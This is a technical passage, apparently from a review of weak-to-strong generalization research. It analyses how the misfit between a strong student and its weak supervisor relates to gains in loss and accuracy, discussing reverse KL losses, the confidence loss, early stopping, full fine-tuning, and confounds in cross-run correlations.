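They also rewrite the relation with reverse cross-entropy, which is the reverse KL divergence plus the entropy of the student's output. From this they conclude that more confident students are more likely to improve on their supervisors. Greater confidence raises the misfit if the reverse cross-entropy stays the same, but it can move the student's output past the true probability. Suppose the weak label is 0.6 and the true probability is 0.7. If the student outputs 0.7, its misfit and gain are both 0.022. If it more confidently outputs 0.8, its misfit rises to 0.092 and its gain falls to −0.007.

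Xu and colleagues trained every parameter of GPT-2 and Qwen language models, so their experiments go beyond frozen representations. To approximate the average supervisor, they trained several weak models on separate parts of the data and averaged their log-probabilities. On Amazon Polarity, students of this combined supervisor had a lower test loss than students of a single weak model, and the difference was smaller for larger students. They take this as support for their condition. But averaging several models usually produces better labels, which would help the student whether or not its gain matched its misfit. Plotting gain against misfit would have tested the relationship more directly, but their main experiments do not include such a plot.

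They also split the students' loss into bias (the error of the average prediction) and variance (the error from differences between training runs). Bias was much larger than variance, and larger students improved mostly because their bias fell. In the ridge example, by contrast, nearly everything the student failed to reproduce was random variation between supervisors, so the example may not describe what happened in these language models.

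Xu and colleagues' other experiments compare training losses, including reverse cross-entropy. This loss is easy to confuse with reverse KL, but the two can have very different minima. Given a weak label of 0.6, a student free to give any answer would copy the label under reverse KL but answer "yes" with certainty under reverse cross-entropy, which has no term that rewards uncertainty. Yao and colleagues prove a bound for reverse cross-entropy, but it adds the logarithm of the number of classes to the student's permitted loss. They call this addition negligible for two classes, where it is 0.69, the same as the loss of a student that always answers 0.5.

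Reverse cross-entropy favours confident predictions, which helps when the weak labels are correct but have low confidence. Xu and colleagues tested this by pulling every weak label towards 0.5, in the most extreme case turning 0.9 into 0.5004. Students trained with reverse cross-entropy remained accurate, while the accuracy of those trained with standard cross-entropy dropped quickly. With unaltered labels, the advantage depended on the task. Reverse cross-entropy produced the more accurate student in all six pairs of models on HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences between chatbot replies, but in only one of six on CAI-Harmless, a dataset about harmless replies. A combined loss, which used reverse cross-entropy for the least confident weak labels and standard cross-entropy for the rest, beat standard training in all 12 comparisons, by between 0.03 and 3.2 percentage points.

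## From lower loss to higher accuracy

The misfit theorems concern a student's loss, but most weak-to-strong studies report accuracy. The disagreement rate between student and supervisor is the natural measure of misfit for accuracy. On yes-or-no questions, an exact formula links this rate to the accuracy gain, whatever the training method.

### Corrected errors and lost answers

When two models answer a yes-or-no question differently, exactly one of them is right. Let $D$ be the disagreement rate and $p$ the share of disagreements on which the student is right. The student corrects its supervisor on a share $Dp$ of all items and replaces a right answer with a wrong one on a share $D(1-p)$. On all other items the two models are both right or both wrong, so

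$$\text{accuracy gain}=Dp-D(1-p)=D(2p-1).$$

The accuracy gain cannot exceed the rate at which the student and supervisor disagree, and equals it only if the student is right every time they disagree. If the student is right in half of the disagreements ($p = 1/2$), the gain is zero, however often they disagree.

Suppose the supervisor's accuracy is 80 percent and the student's is 85. Very different disagreement rates are compatible with this gain of 5 points:

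| Disagreement rate | Errors corrected (points) | Right answers lost (points) | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 15% | 10 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 25% | 15 | 10 | 0.60 |
| 35% | 20 | 15 | 0.57 |

The formula is a special case of the squared-loss identity, in which the gain is the misfit plus a cross term. If every output is 0 or 1, the misfit is the disagreement rate, and the cross term is −2 for each item that the supervisor gets right and the student gets wrong, and zero for every other item. The cross term is therefore never positive, so the accuracy gain is at most the disagreement rate. Under the theorem's conditions, by contrast, the loss gain is at least the misfit. The theorem doesn't apply to models that output only 0 or 1, because their class isn't convex.

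As in Li and Cai's coin-flip example, we can't tell from the two models' answers alone whether the student is more accurate than its supervisor. Reversing the true answer to every question the models disagree on would turn a gain into an equal loss and leave the disagreement rate unchanged.

A developer who can get some true labels should therefore use them on the disputed items. If the disagreement rate is 15 percent and $p$ is two thirds, labeling 100 randomly chosen disputed items estimates the gain with a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the 100 items were instead chosen at random from the whole test set, only about 15 would be disputed, and the standard error would be about 3.8 points.

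### More than two classes

With more classes, both models can be wrong in different ways. If $q$ is the share of disagreements on which the supervisor is right, then

$$\text{accuracy gain}=D(p-q).$$

Suppose the models disagree on 25 of every 100 items. The student is right on 12 of these, the supervisor on 7, and neither on 6. The accuracy gain is again 5 points, although the student is right on only 48 percent of the disagreements.

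A student can also disagree more with its supervisor without becoming more accurate, by replacing one wrong answer with another. The chess experiments of Burns and colleagues, where models had to find the best next move, may be an example. Larger students agreed less with their supervisors, but when the supervisors were the smallest models, the students' accuracy hardly changed with student size, and the students recovered almost none of the performance gap. The extra disagreements must have been cases where both moves were wrong, or where students got a supervisor's correct answer wrong about as often as they corrected a wrong one.

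### When loss and accuracy come apart

A student can lower its loss without changing any decision. Suppose a supervisor gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.6 on every question and is right 80 percent of the time. A student that chooses the same answers but gives them a probability of 0.8 lowers the average cross-entropy from 0.592 to 0.500. The loss gain of 0.092 equals the reverse KL misfit, exactly as the theory predicts, but the disagreement rate and the accuracy gain are both zero.

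Decisions can also change with almost no effect on the loss. If the supervisor gives the right answer a probability of 0.49 on a tenth of the items and the student gives it 0.51, accuracy rises by 10 points, but the average loss falls by only 0.004.

Accuracy can fall even when every condition of the theorem holds. In the earlier example, the student must give the same probability of "yes" on two equally common inputs, and it trains with reverse KL, so it averages the logits of the weak labels. If the true probability of "yes" is now 0.6 on both inputs, the best answer is always "yes".

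| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability of "yes" | 0.60 | 0.60 | |
| Supervisor | 0.60 | 0.10 | 50% |
| Student | 0.29 | 0.29 | 40% |

The loss gain is 0.168, exactly equal to the misfit. On the second input, where the supervisor was confidently wrong, the student is much closer to the truth, but its answer stays the same. On the first input, the student moves to the wrong side of 0.5. The models disagree on half the items and the student is right on 40 percent of those, so the formula gives an accuracy gain of $0.5\times(0.8-1)=-0.1$.

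Mulgund and Pabbaraju's cross-entropy guarantee therefore doesn't extend to accuracy. Any evidence of a link between misfit and accuracy has to come from measuring how often real students are right when they disagree with their supervisors.

### Agreement in the first experiments

Burns and colleagues made the first such measurements in 2023, with models from the GPT-4 family. They measured agreement, which is one minus the disagreement rate, on all test items and separately on the items the supervisor got right and the items it got wrong. They published the values only as plots, but their description puts some limits on $p$.

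After plain training on weak labels, agreement was consistently high and often well above the supervisor's accuracy. Where agreement exceeds that accuracy, the disagreement rate is below the supervisor's error rate, and on a two-class task the student has copied more errors than it introduced. For a supervisor with 80 percent accuracy and a student with 85, the disagreement rate would then be under 20 percent and $p$ above 0.625.

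Larger students agreed less with their supervisors, and agreement fell most on the supervisors' errors. Burns and colleagues found this surprising, because a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it receives. This pattern favours accuracy. If a larger student corrects more errors than a smaller one and loses about as many right answers, $D$ and $p$ both rise, and both increase the gain.

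They suspected that the result depended on how easily a student could reproduce its supervisor's errors, and tested this with linear heads on SciQ, the set of science questions. In one version, the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, so the student could in principle copy it perfectly. The student agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, and barely improved on its accuracy. In another, they trained the student on true labels, flipping enough of them at random to match that supervisor's accuracy. The student couldn't predict the flips and became much more accurate than its labels. A student that learned the task perfectly would disagree only with wrong labels, so its $p$ would be 1 and its gain would equal the disagreement rate.

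### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues also changed the training loss to make students copy fewer errors. Their auxiliary confidence loss replaces each weak label $w$ with a mixture of the label and the student's own current decision $\hat s$, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no":

$$\text{training target}=(1-\alpha)\,w+\alpha\,\hat s.$$

The weight $\alpha$ rises from zero over the first fifth of training, then stays at 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, so the student begins by learning mainly from the supervisor. If the weak label is 0.2 and the student predicts "yes", the target is 0.6 with the lower weight and 0.8 with the higher one. At either weight, no weak label can move the target past 0.5 to the supervisor's answer. To keep the student from drifting towards one answer, the method counts the half of each batch with the highest outputs as "yes", which suits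 tasks with balanced classes.

A student trained in this way no longer minimises its misfit, so the misfit theorem doesn't apply. The accuracy formula still does.

The confidence loss considerably lowered the student's agreement with the supervisor, mainly on items where the supervisor was wrong. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language tasks rose from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than with plain training.

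In a few cases, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy. With two classes, this can happen only if the student corrects more than half of its supervisor's errors, but $p$ need not have been high. For example, in the 25 percent row of the first table above, agreement is 75 percent and the student's accuracy is 85 percent. The student corrects 15 of the supervisor's 20 points of error but loses 10 points of the supervisor's right answers.

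Weak-to-strong training largely failed when the student could easily copy the supervisor's answer. Burns and colleagues added that answer to the text of every question, and the student then recovered about zero percent of the gap with plain training and 5 percent with the confidence loss. A student that repeats the supervisor's answer has a disagreement rate near zero, which leaves almost no room for a gain.

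The benefits were smaller in later tests on other models. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), the confidence loss raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student from 77.5 to 79.3 percent when a much smaller Pythia model supervised it. Yao and colleagues saw a slight improvement with GPT-2 models, using a weight of only 0.2.

### A later estimate of $p$

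*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) contains enough detail to estimate $p$ for newer models. It paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained the students with the confidence loss on 15 of the two-class tasks from the original experiment. On average, the supervisors were right on 79.2 percent of test items and the trained students on 82.5 percent, a gain of 3.3 points.

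The researchers also trained each strong model on true labels to serve as a ceiling, and divided the test items by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model each got them right. The shares in this table follow from the average accuracies.

| Supervisor | Ceiling model | Share of items | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 76% | 97% |
| right | wrong | 3% | 42% |
| wrong | right | 10% | 72% |
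| wrong | wrong | 11% | 12% |

Together, these figures imply that the students kept about 95 percent of their supervisors' right answers and corrected about 41 percent of the errors. The corrections added roughly 8.5 points of accuracy and the lost right answers removed 3.8, so the disagreement rate was about 12 percent and $p$ was about 0.69. However, this calculation multiplies averages taken over different tasks, and it implies a gain of 4.7 points, which is larger than the measured gain of 3.3. Using the measured gain with the same disagreement rate gives a $p$ of about 0.63. The true value of $p$ was probably near two thirds, which makes the gain about a third of the disagreement rate.

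Nearly half of the lost answers came from the 3 percent of items that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong. When the student disagreed with the supervisor on these items, it often lost knowledge that the supervisor had and the strong model lacked. Similarly, a regression student loses the part of the target that its representation cannot express.

Random variation in training can also produce disagreement. When the researchers trained a model on a different random half of the true labels, 10 to 11 percent of its predictions changed. Two equally accurate models have a $p$ of one half, so such disagreements produce no gain. A disagreement rate of 12 percent is therefore weak evidence of improvement by itself.

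The estimate probably overstates the benefit of weak supervision somewhat, because the researchers dropped three weaker supervisors after finding that training made some students less accurate. Their results also confirm the need for fresh data. When the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model was right, the students answered correctly on 72 percent of test items but only 56 percent of the items they had trained on.

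*Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) gives a more recent count of copied errors, for the task of finding and classifying names in text. It trained one model on another's labels, though not as a weak-to-strong experiment. About 80 percent of the names that the trained model missed or marked only partly were in places where the labelling model had also made an error. For names given the wrong type, the figure was 55 percent. The rest were new errors. How much a student copies can therefore depend on the kind of mistake, even within one task. These counts leave out the labelling errors that the trained model corrected, so they don't give a value for $p$.

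### When more disagreement means less accuracy

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a bound in which disagreement counts against the student. They assume that many wrongly labelled inputs have close neighbours with correct labels, such as paraphrases of the same review. A student that treats neighbours alike cannot copy the error without contradicting the correct label next to it. Let $c$ measure how strongly the two groups of inputs are connected, and let $e$ be the supervisor's error rate. If the student always treats neighbours alike and its disagreement rate is not too high, the bound becomes

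$$\text{accuracy gain}\ge 1.5\,c\,e-D.$$

For example, with $e=0.2$, $c=0.8$ and $D=0.15$, the gain is at least 9 points. On a two-class task, the accuracy gain also equals twice the share of examples where the student corrects the supervisor's error, minus the disagreement rate. The bound guarantees a minimum number of corrections. Any disagreement beyond that minimum could be a case where the supervisor was right and the student is wrong, so it lowers the guaranteed gain.

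Their experiment used film reviews and a very crude supervisor, a rule that called a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible" and negative if it appeared less often. The student was a linear head on a frozen text representation. The table shows results for the reviews on which the rule gave an answer. The values of $p$ are approximate because the student's figures are the worst of five runs.

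| True class | Supervisor's error | Disagreement rate | Student's error | Implied $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 12% | 4% | 0.79 |
| Positive | 33% | 29% | 35% | 0.47 |

The student disagreed with the rule more than twice as often on positive reviews as on negative ones, yet its accuracy fell slightly on positive reviews and rose by 7 points on negative ones. The connection between correctly and wrongly labelled reviews, $c$, was a better predictor of the change in accuracy. Lang and colleagues measured $c$ at about 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones, and their full bound guaranteed an improvement only for the negative class. However, they needed true labels to measure $c$, because they had to tell the rule's errors from its correct answers.

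## Full fine-tuning

Most weak-to-strong experiments train all of the student's parameters, which violates several conditions that the misfit relation depends on. A fully fine-tuned student can usually copy its supervisor with enough training, so its misfit depends partly on when training stops. In published runs with language models, accuracy often rises and then falls, and a few students end up less accurate than their supervisors. No study appears to have plotted gain against misfit for fully fine-tuned students.

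### Which conditions fail

Unlike with linear heads, averaging the weights of two whole networks doesn't average their outputs. Usually no setting of the parameters computes that average exactly, so the set of functions the student can represent isn't convex. Mulgund and Pabbaraju concede that convexity may fail in most practical cases. Their remedy is to average many heads on a fixed representation, so the equivalent for full fine-tuning would be to average the outputs of many complete copies of the student.

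Realizability, on the other hand, becomes easier to satisfy. Burns and colleagues found that even weak labels improved the representation in their language tasks. When they fine-tuned the student on weak labels and then trained a new head on true labels, accuracy averaged 78 percent, compared with 72 percent for heads on the original representation. The new head was also noticeably more accurate than the weakly trained student itself, so the student's features contained information about the right answers that its outputs didn't use. The representation floor therefore changes during training, and there is no single floor to subtract from the misfit.

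The same flexibility probably lets a large language model copy a small one almost exactly, which would leave no misfit and no gain. Any gain must then come from a student that hasn't reached the best fit to the weak labels, either because training stopped early or because the weak labels were too few to determine the supervisor's function. In both cases, the student doesn't meet the theorem's condition that it be the true minimiser.

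### How misfit changes during a run

A simple model shows how stopping early affects the relation between misfit and gain. Suppose training moves the student's output on every input the same fraction of the way from its starting value to the weak label. The student starts with a mean squared error of 1.5, the supervisor's is 1, and their errors are uncorrelated. If a fraction $u$ of the distance remains when training stops, the misfit is $2.5u^2$ and the gain is $2u-2.5u^2$.

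| Distance covered | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 40% | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The student does best after 60 percent of the distance, where the gain equals the misfit. The two are equal because a small step towards the weak labels from that point does not change the student's error, which is possible only if the cross term is zero. Before that point the misfit is larger than the gain, and after it the misfit is smaller.

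Two rows of the table show a gain of 0.3, one with a misfit of 0.9 and the other with a misfit of 0.1. Both have the same student, supervisor and task, and only the length of training differs. Real fine-tuning is less regular because a network learns some items sooner than others, but the misfit still depends on the learning rate and the number of passes through the data as well as on the representation.

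### A bound that needs no convexity

The earlier bound on the loss gain, proportional to the square root of the misfit, requires none of the three conditions, so it also covers full fine-tuning. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao and colleagues prove that it limits losses as well as gains:

$$|\text{loss gain}|\le C\sqrt{\text{misfit}},$$

Here the misfit is the forward KL divergence and $C$ is a constant.

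The square root appears because a small move changes the gain much more than it changes the misfit. Suppose the weak label is 0.5 on every item.

| Student's output | Misfit | Gain if every answer is "yes" | Gain if every answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.005 | 0.095 | −0.105 |
| 0.60 | 0.020 | 0.182 | −0.223 |

Doubling the student's move from 0.05 to 0.10 quadruples the misfit but only about doubles the gain or loss.

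Some misfit is therefore necessary for a gain but never sufficient, because the bound permits a loss as large as the permitted gain.

Yao and colleagues prove a similar bound for calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On yes-or-no questions, the student's and supervisor's calibration errors differ by at most $\sqrt{1-e^{-\text{misfit}}}$. A misfit of 0.01 allows a difference of about 0.10, more than twice the calibration error of 0.042 that they measured for their smallest GPT-2 model. Like the bound on the gain, this one is informative mainly when the misfit is extremely small.

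### Accuracy over the course of training

Burns et al. (2023) saw accuracy decline during training, but this depended on how much larger the student was than its supervisor. When the student was only slightly larger, accuracy on the chatbot-preference task typically rose throughout training. Stopping at the best point typically raised the recovered share of the performance gap by about 5 percentage points on this task, compared with 15 on the language tasks.

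On the language tasks, choosing the stopping point from the weak labels alone recovered about 10 points less than choosing it with true labels. A good fit to the weak labels was thus a poor guide to when the student was most accurate.

Yao and colleagues deliberately extended training, using GPT-2 and Pythia models. Each item in their dataset, CAI-Harmless, has a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected reply. A model scores each reply, and the sigmoid of the difference between the scores is the model's probability that the first reply is preferred. The supervisors' training data, the weakly labelled data and the test set each had 4,000 items. In the main runs, each student made one pass through its data.

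In the longer runs, the smallest model in each family supervised the three larger ones. The students' accuracy and calibration error both fell as the number of passes grew. Their calibration errors moved towards those of their supervisors, which were the least accurate models but well calibrated. Yao and colleagues conclude that longer training lowers the misfit and brings the students' performance back to that of their supervisors. However, their plots show accuracy and calibration error, not misfit on new data. More passes almost certainly improved the fit to the training labels, but a student that memorises those labels can still make predictions far from its supervisor's on new data.

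The smallest GPT-2 model had an accuracy of 90.95 percent, and its largest student, GPT-2-XL, fell below that after enough training passes. Yao and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, but copying the supervisor cannot explain all of it, because a perfect copy would also score 90.95 percent. GPT-2-XL must still have disagreed with its supervisor on some test items and been wrong on more than half of them. Some of its remaining misfit was therefore harmful, as one would expect if it had memorised particular training labels.

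A student that is worse than its supervisor contradicts the simple relation, in which the gain is at least as large as the misfit and so can't be negative. But the theorems concern loss, and the shortfall here is in accuracy. Since calibration improved as accuracy fell, GPT-2-XL's test loss may not show the same contradiction. The test set also has only 4,000 items, so an accuracy near 91 percent has a standard error of about 0.45 points, and a very small shortfall could be chance.

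It is also unclear whether these runs used full fine-tuning. Yao and colleagues say they fine-tuned each model with an added linear head, but they do not specify which parameters they updated, either in the set-up or in the training appendix. Their learning rate of $10^{-5}$ is typical of full fine-tuning, but members of the same group later used the same rate with a frozen representation. The overfitting does not settle the question either, because a head trained alone could also overfit. On GPT-2-XL, it has 1,600 weights and only 4,000 labels to learn from. The runs are therefore good evidence that the length of training matters, but weaker evidence about what changes when the representation is also trained.

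### Forward and reverse KL in language models

Yao and colleagues compared the two directions of KL using the same two model families on CAI-Harmless and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, again with 4,000 items in each set. Each family's four model sizes give six supervisor–student pairs, or 12 settings across the two datasets. They trained every student for one pass and averaged the results over three random seeds. In describing the set-up, they again don't specify which parameters they trained.

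Among the GPT-2 models, reverse KL produced a more accurate student than forward KL in all 12 settings, and reverse cross-entropy did at least as well as standard cross-entropy in 10. Among the Pythia models, reverse losses were ahead in only 7 of 12 settings, and they would do at least that well 39 percent of the time if each setting were a coin toss. Yao and colleagues suggest that Pythia supervisors make fewer noisy predictions, so a reverse loss has less noise to filter out. The Pythia results and the mixed results of Xu and colleagues suggest that the advantage of reverse losses isn't general.

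With the reverse losses, GPT-2 students matched or beat their supervisors in 10 of 12 settings, and Pythia students beat theirs in 10 of 12. Yao and colleagues take these counts as support for their theorem, but acknowledge that its assumptions may fail when a very complex model learns from few examples. The counts are a weak test because students often beat their supervisors under standard training too. The theorem also makes a more specific prediction about the size of the gain, which accuracy figures alone aren't enough to test.

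When a student is free to copy its supervisor, forward and reverse KL have the same minimum, a perfect copy, so any advantage of reverse KL must come from the path that training takes. Let $s$ be the student's probability on one item and $w$ the weak label. Both losses push the student's logit towards the supervisor's. The gradient with respect to the student's logit has magnitude $|s-w|$ for forward KL and $s(1-s)\,|\operatorname{logit}s-\operatorname{logit}w|$ for reverse KL.

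| Student's output | Weak label | Push under forward KL | Push under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.16 |

Reverse KL moves an undecided student towards a confident label faster than forward KL does. Once the student is confident, an unsure label that contradicts it has less than a third of the effect it would have under forward KL. In a short run, this works somewhat like early stopping on the items where the student is already confident. The remaining misfit is more likely to be useful if the student's confidence is well founded, but otherwise the loss makes the student's mistakes harder to correct.

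### Why students drift back to the supervisor's errors

Early stopping will help if wrong labels take longer to learn than right ones. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that this can happen in a nonlinear network with plenty of data. At the right stopping point, the student matches every correct weak label in the training set and disagrees with every wrong one. It is right in every disagreement, so its accuracy gain on the training items equals the disagreement rate, which is also the supervisor's error rate. If training continues to convergence, the network can end up at a solution that generalises poorly, even though good solutions exist.

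A student can also lose knowledge that it had before fine-tuning. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the target depends on an easy feature, which the supervisor can teach, and a hard one, which only the student knows from pretraining. The student can learn the easy feature in a single gradient step on weak labels while keeping the hard one. Too much training on these labels can make it forget the hard feature, because they contain nothing that would preserve it.

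Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, extend this analysis to many gradient steps. Their true reward is a sum of parts, one for each task, and the supervisor has learned only one part. The student is a two-layer network whose neurons already specialise in different tasks. It starts with information about roughly where the supervisor's feature lies, but has not learned the feature itself. They prove that the student can learn this feature from weak labels without losing the others, provided that almost all the training inputs concern the supervisor's task and the other tasks have enough neurons or little enough weight in the reward. The guarantee applies at the end of a fixed number of steps, which they offer as a theoretical reason for stopping early.

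In the two-task simulation, neurons that started out well placed reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the supervisor's feature after 10,000 steps of weak-to-strong training, where 1 is a perfect match. Neurons for the other task stayed almost perfectly aligned with their own feature. Under ordinary fine-tuning on the true reward for the first task, the second task's neurons drifted towards the first task's feature. These results aren't directly comparable, because weak-to-strong training also used different inputs and transformed labels.

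The guarantee covers only the features in the network's first layer. Awano and Suzuki point out that fitting the second layer to the weak labels would push the weights on the other tasks' neurons to zero, since the supervisor's output contains nothing from those tasks. Suppose the reward has two independent parts with mean squares of 0.6 and 0.4, and the supervisor has learned only the first. A student that knows both parts has a misfit of 0.4 and a gain of 0.4. If it trains until its output matches the weak labels, it loses the second part, and the misfit and the gain both fall to zero. In this example, the misfit measures how much knowledge from pretraining the student has kept.

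Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse when a student moves towards the truth. In their theory, each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its output is a fixed nonlinear function of the input's component along that direction. Pretraining gives the student a starting direction, and training on weak labels then rotates it. Let $r$ be the student's distance from the true direction. Near the truth, the pull towards it is at least $\mu r^2-\varphi r$, where $\mu$ depends on the shape of the loss and $\varphi$ measures the bias in the supervisor's labels. The first term is larger as long as $r$ is greater than $\varphi/\mu$, but closer to the truth than that, the supervisor's bias can outweigh it.

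This explains why progress stalls, but the theorem gives only an upper limit on the student's distance from the truth and doesn't predict a return to the supervisor's errors. In a simulation of 2,000 training steps, however, students that started with a correlation of at least 0.7 with the true direction improved quickly, levelled off and then slowly slid back towards the supervisor's level. The supervisor's own direction fits the weak labels perfectly, so nothing in the loss prevents the slide.

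This simulation is less impressive than it seems because the student was ahead of its supervisor before it saw a weak label. The student began with a correlation of 0.7 with the truth, which puts it at a distance of 0.77, while the supervisor had a correlation of 0.5 and a distance of 1. Another simulation is more convincing because its student began behind the supervisor and overtook it. This worked at learning rates between about $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$, while rates above about $10^{-2}$ ruined even the students with the best starting points.

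Yao and colleagues also tested how pretraining affects real language models, using 154 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. For each checkpoint, they trained a linear head on the frozen representation with weak labels from a model of about 1 billion parameters. The earliest checkpoints did poorly, later ones overtook the supervisor, and accuracy then levelled off with some fluctuation. They interpreted the plateau as the limit set by errors in the weak labels. But each point is a separate student trained for one pass, so the plots can't show whether a student drifts back during fine-tuning.

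The checkpoint results instead suggest that the representation floor matters. The accuracy of a head trained on true labels predicted the weakly trained student's accuracy, with $R^2$ values from 0.44 to 0.90 across the two model families and two datasets. Both measurements use the same features, so a close relation is unsurprising. Loss on ordinary pretraining evaluations was a worse predictor in three of the four cases and about equally good in the fourth, OLMo on HH-RLHF.

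### The missing test

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* comes closest to testing misfit on fine-tuned language models. It tests whether similarity between supervisor and student predicts the gain, but it measures similarity before the student is trained on any weak labels. A student that starts out very different from its supervisor may closely match it after training.

A direct test would need to separate the effect of the training schedule from that of the representation:

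1. Fine-tune all parameters of several students on the same supervisor's labels, and train heads on the same models' frozen representations for comparison.
2. Save each student at regular intervals, including well past the point where accuracy peaks.
3. At every interval, use fresh data to measure the misfit in both directions of KL, the disagreement rate, the loss gain and the accuracy gain.
4. Repeat each run with different random seeds and at least two learning rates.
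5. Choose one stopping rule in advance that needs no true labels, and compare students at the points it selects.

The intervals within a run would show whether the gain equals the misfit near the peak, as in the simple model above. They shouldn't count as independent data points, because they come from the same student. Comparing students at the chosen stopping points would test whether misfit predicts which improved more. The repeated seeds would show how much of the disagreement is random.

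The test set would have to be larger than those in the Yao studies. If student and supervisor disagree on 12 percent of 4,000 items, the accuracy gain has a standard error of about 0.55 points, so a true gain of 1 point would be hard to distinguish from zero. With 40,000 items, the standard error would fall to about 0.17 points. Models the size of GPT-2 would be enough for a first version, and the extra measurements require only running models the experimenters have already trained.

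## Comparisons across tasks, supervisors and students

Most of the evidence on misfit comes from comparing many runs. Some studies vary the supervisor, some the student and some the task, and a correlation between misfit and gain means something different in each case. If only the supervisor varies, the correlation can be perfect even when the student has learned nothing from the weak labels.

### A correlation without any teaching

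Take the squared loss, and let $W$ be the supervisor's error and $c$ the student's. Let $h$ be their shared error, the average over inputs of the product of the two models' deviations from the truth. It is positive if the models tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same inputs, and zero if their errors are uncorrelated. Expanding the square gives

$$\text{misfit}=W+c-2h,\qquad \text{gain}=W-c=\text{misfit}-2(c-h).$$

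Now suppose a student trained only on true labels, never saw a weak label, and makes errors uncorrelated with those of every supervisor. Then $h=0$, the misfit is $W+c$ and the gain is $W-c$. If we compare this one student with many supervisors, $c$ stays the same and

$$\text{gain}=\text{misfit}-2c.$$

The points for misfit and accuracy gain lie exactly on a line with a slope of 1. Worse supervisors differ more from the student and are easier to outperform, so misfit and gain rise together.

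In the theorem's equality case, $h=c$, so all of the student's error is copied from the supervisor and the points lie on the diagonal. The table compares the two explanations.

| Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain | Misfit if the error is copied | Misfit if the errors are uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 9 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
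| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

In the first three rows, only the supervisor changes, and both kinds of misfit rise with the gain, so a slope of 1 is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems. The two explanations differ in how far the points fall below the diagonal, but this difference is hard to see when the student is accurate. For example, if the errors are uncorrelated and $c$ is 1 percent of $W$, the gain is only about 2 percent below the misfit.

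The problem remains when both models vary. If their errors are uncorrelated, the covariance between misfit and gain across a set of runs is the variance of $W$ minus the variance of $c$, so it is positive whenever the supervisors' errors vary more than the students'. If $W$ and $c$ vary independently and $W$ has twice the standard deviation of $c$, the correlation is 0.6.

The molecular experiments of Charikar and colleagues allow a rough check, because their published errors determine $h/c$, which is 0 for uncorrelated errors and 1 in the equality case. This ratio was 0.92 to 0.98 on Lipop, 0.18 to 0.65 on ESOL and 0.48 to 0.99 on FreeSolv. The Lipop students clearly shared most of their supervisors' errors, but may not have copied them from the supervisors. The students' errors hardly varied with the supervisor, which would also happen if students and supervisors missed much the same part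 of the target.

Even a point on the diagonal doesn't prove that the student learned anything from the weak labels. Suppose every supervisor has the same error, with a mean square of 1, plus independent noise with a mean square of 3. A student that picked up the shared error in pretraining, but has none of the noise, has a mean squared error of 1. The gain and the misfit are both 3, although the student was never trained on a weak label. The relation that Xu and colleagues derived allows for this because it requires only that the student match the average supervisor, however it came to do so.

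### Tests that separate the explanations

The simplest remedy is to hold the supervisor fixed and vary the student. In the rows of the table where the supervisor's error is 5, the gain increases with misfit (slope 1) if the students copied their errors from the supervisor, and decreases with misfit (slope −1) if the errors are uncorrelated.

Real students probably fall between these extremes. If they all share the same fraction of their error with the supervisor, the slope changes sign when that fraction is one half. At that point, the misfit equals the supervisor's error whatever the student's error is, so it provides no information about the student's error. On ESOL, the fraction was between 0.38 and 0.57 for six of the eight supervisors, which helps explain why misfit predicted the gain so poorly there.

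In Mulgund and Pabbaraju's language experiments, which used a fixed supervisor, students with more misfit had lower loss. Uncorrelated errors would normally produce the opposite pattern, so this result is more informative than a similar correlation across supervisors. However, it comes from only three students, ordered by size.

When the supervisor must vary, researchers can control for its error, $W$, by regressing the gain on both $W$ and the misfit. If the students copied their errors from the supervisor, the misfit has a coefficient of 1 and $W$ has a coefficient of 0. If the errors are uncorrelated and the students vary in accuracy, the gain is $2W-\text{misfit}$, so the misfit has a coefficient of −1 and $W$ has a coefficient of 2.

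A third check uses a student trained on true labels, which most experiments include as the strong ceiling. Researchers can compute its misfit and gain against every supervisor, just as for the weakly trained students. Any relation between misfit and gain that also appears for this model cannot come from weak supervision. The comparison also accounts for questions that are hard for everyone, because the ceiling model shares the supervisors' errors on them.

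Comparing each student with the supervisors that did not train it is another check that takes little extra work. Eight supervisors and their eight students give 56 of these mismatched pairs. If they lie as close to the diagonal as the true pairs, the weak labels are unlikely to be the reason the true pairs lie near it.

### Why raw misfit doesn't compare across tasks

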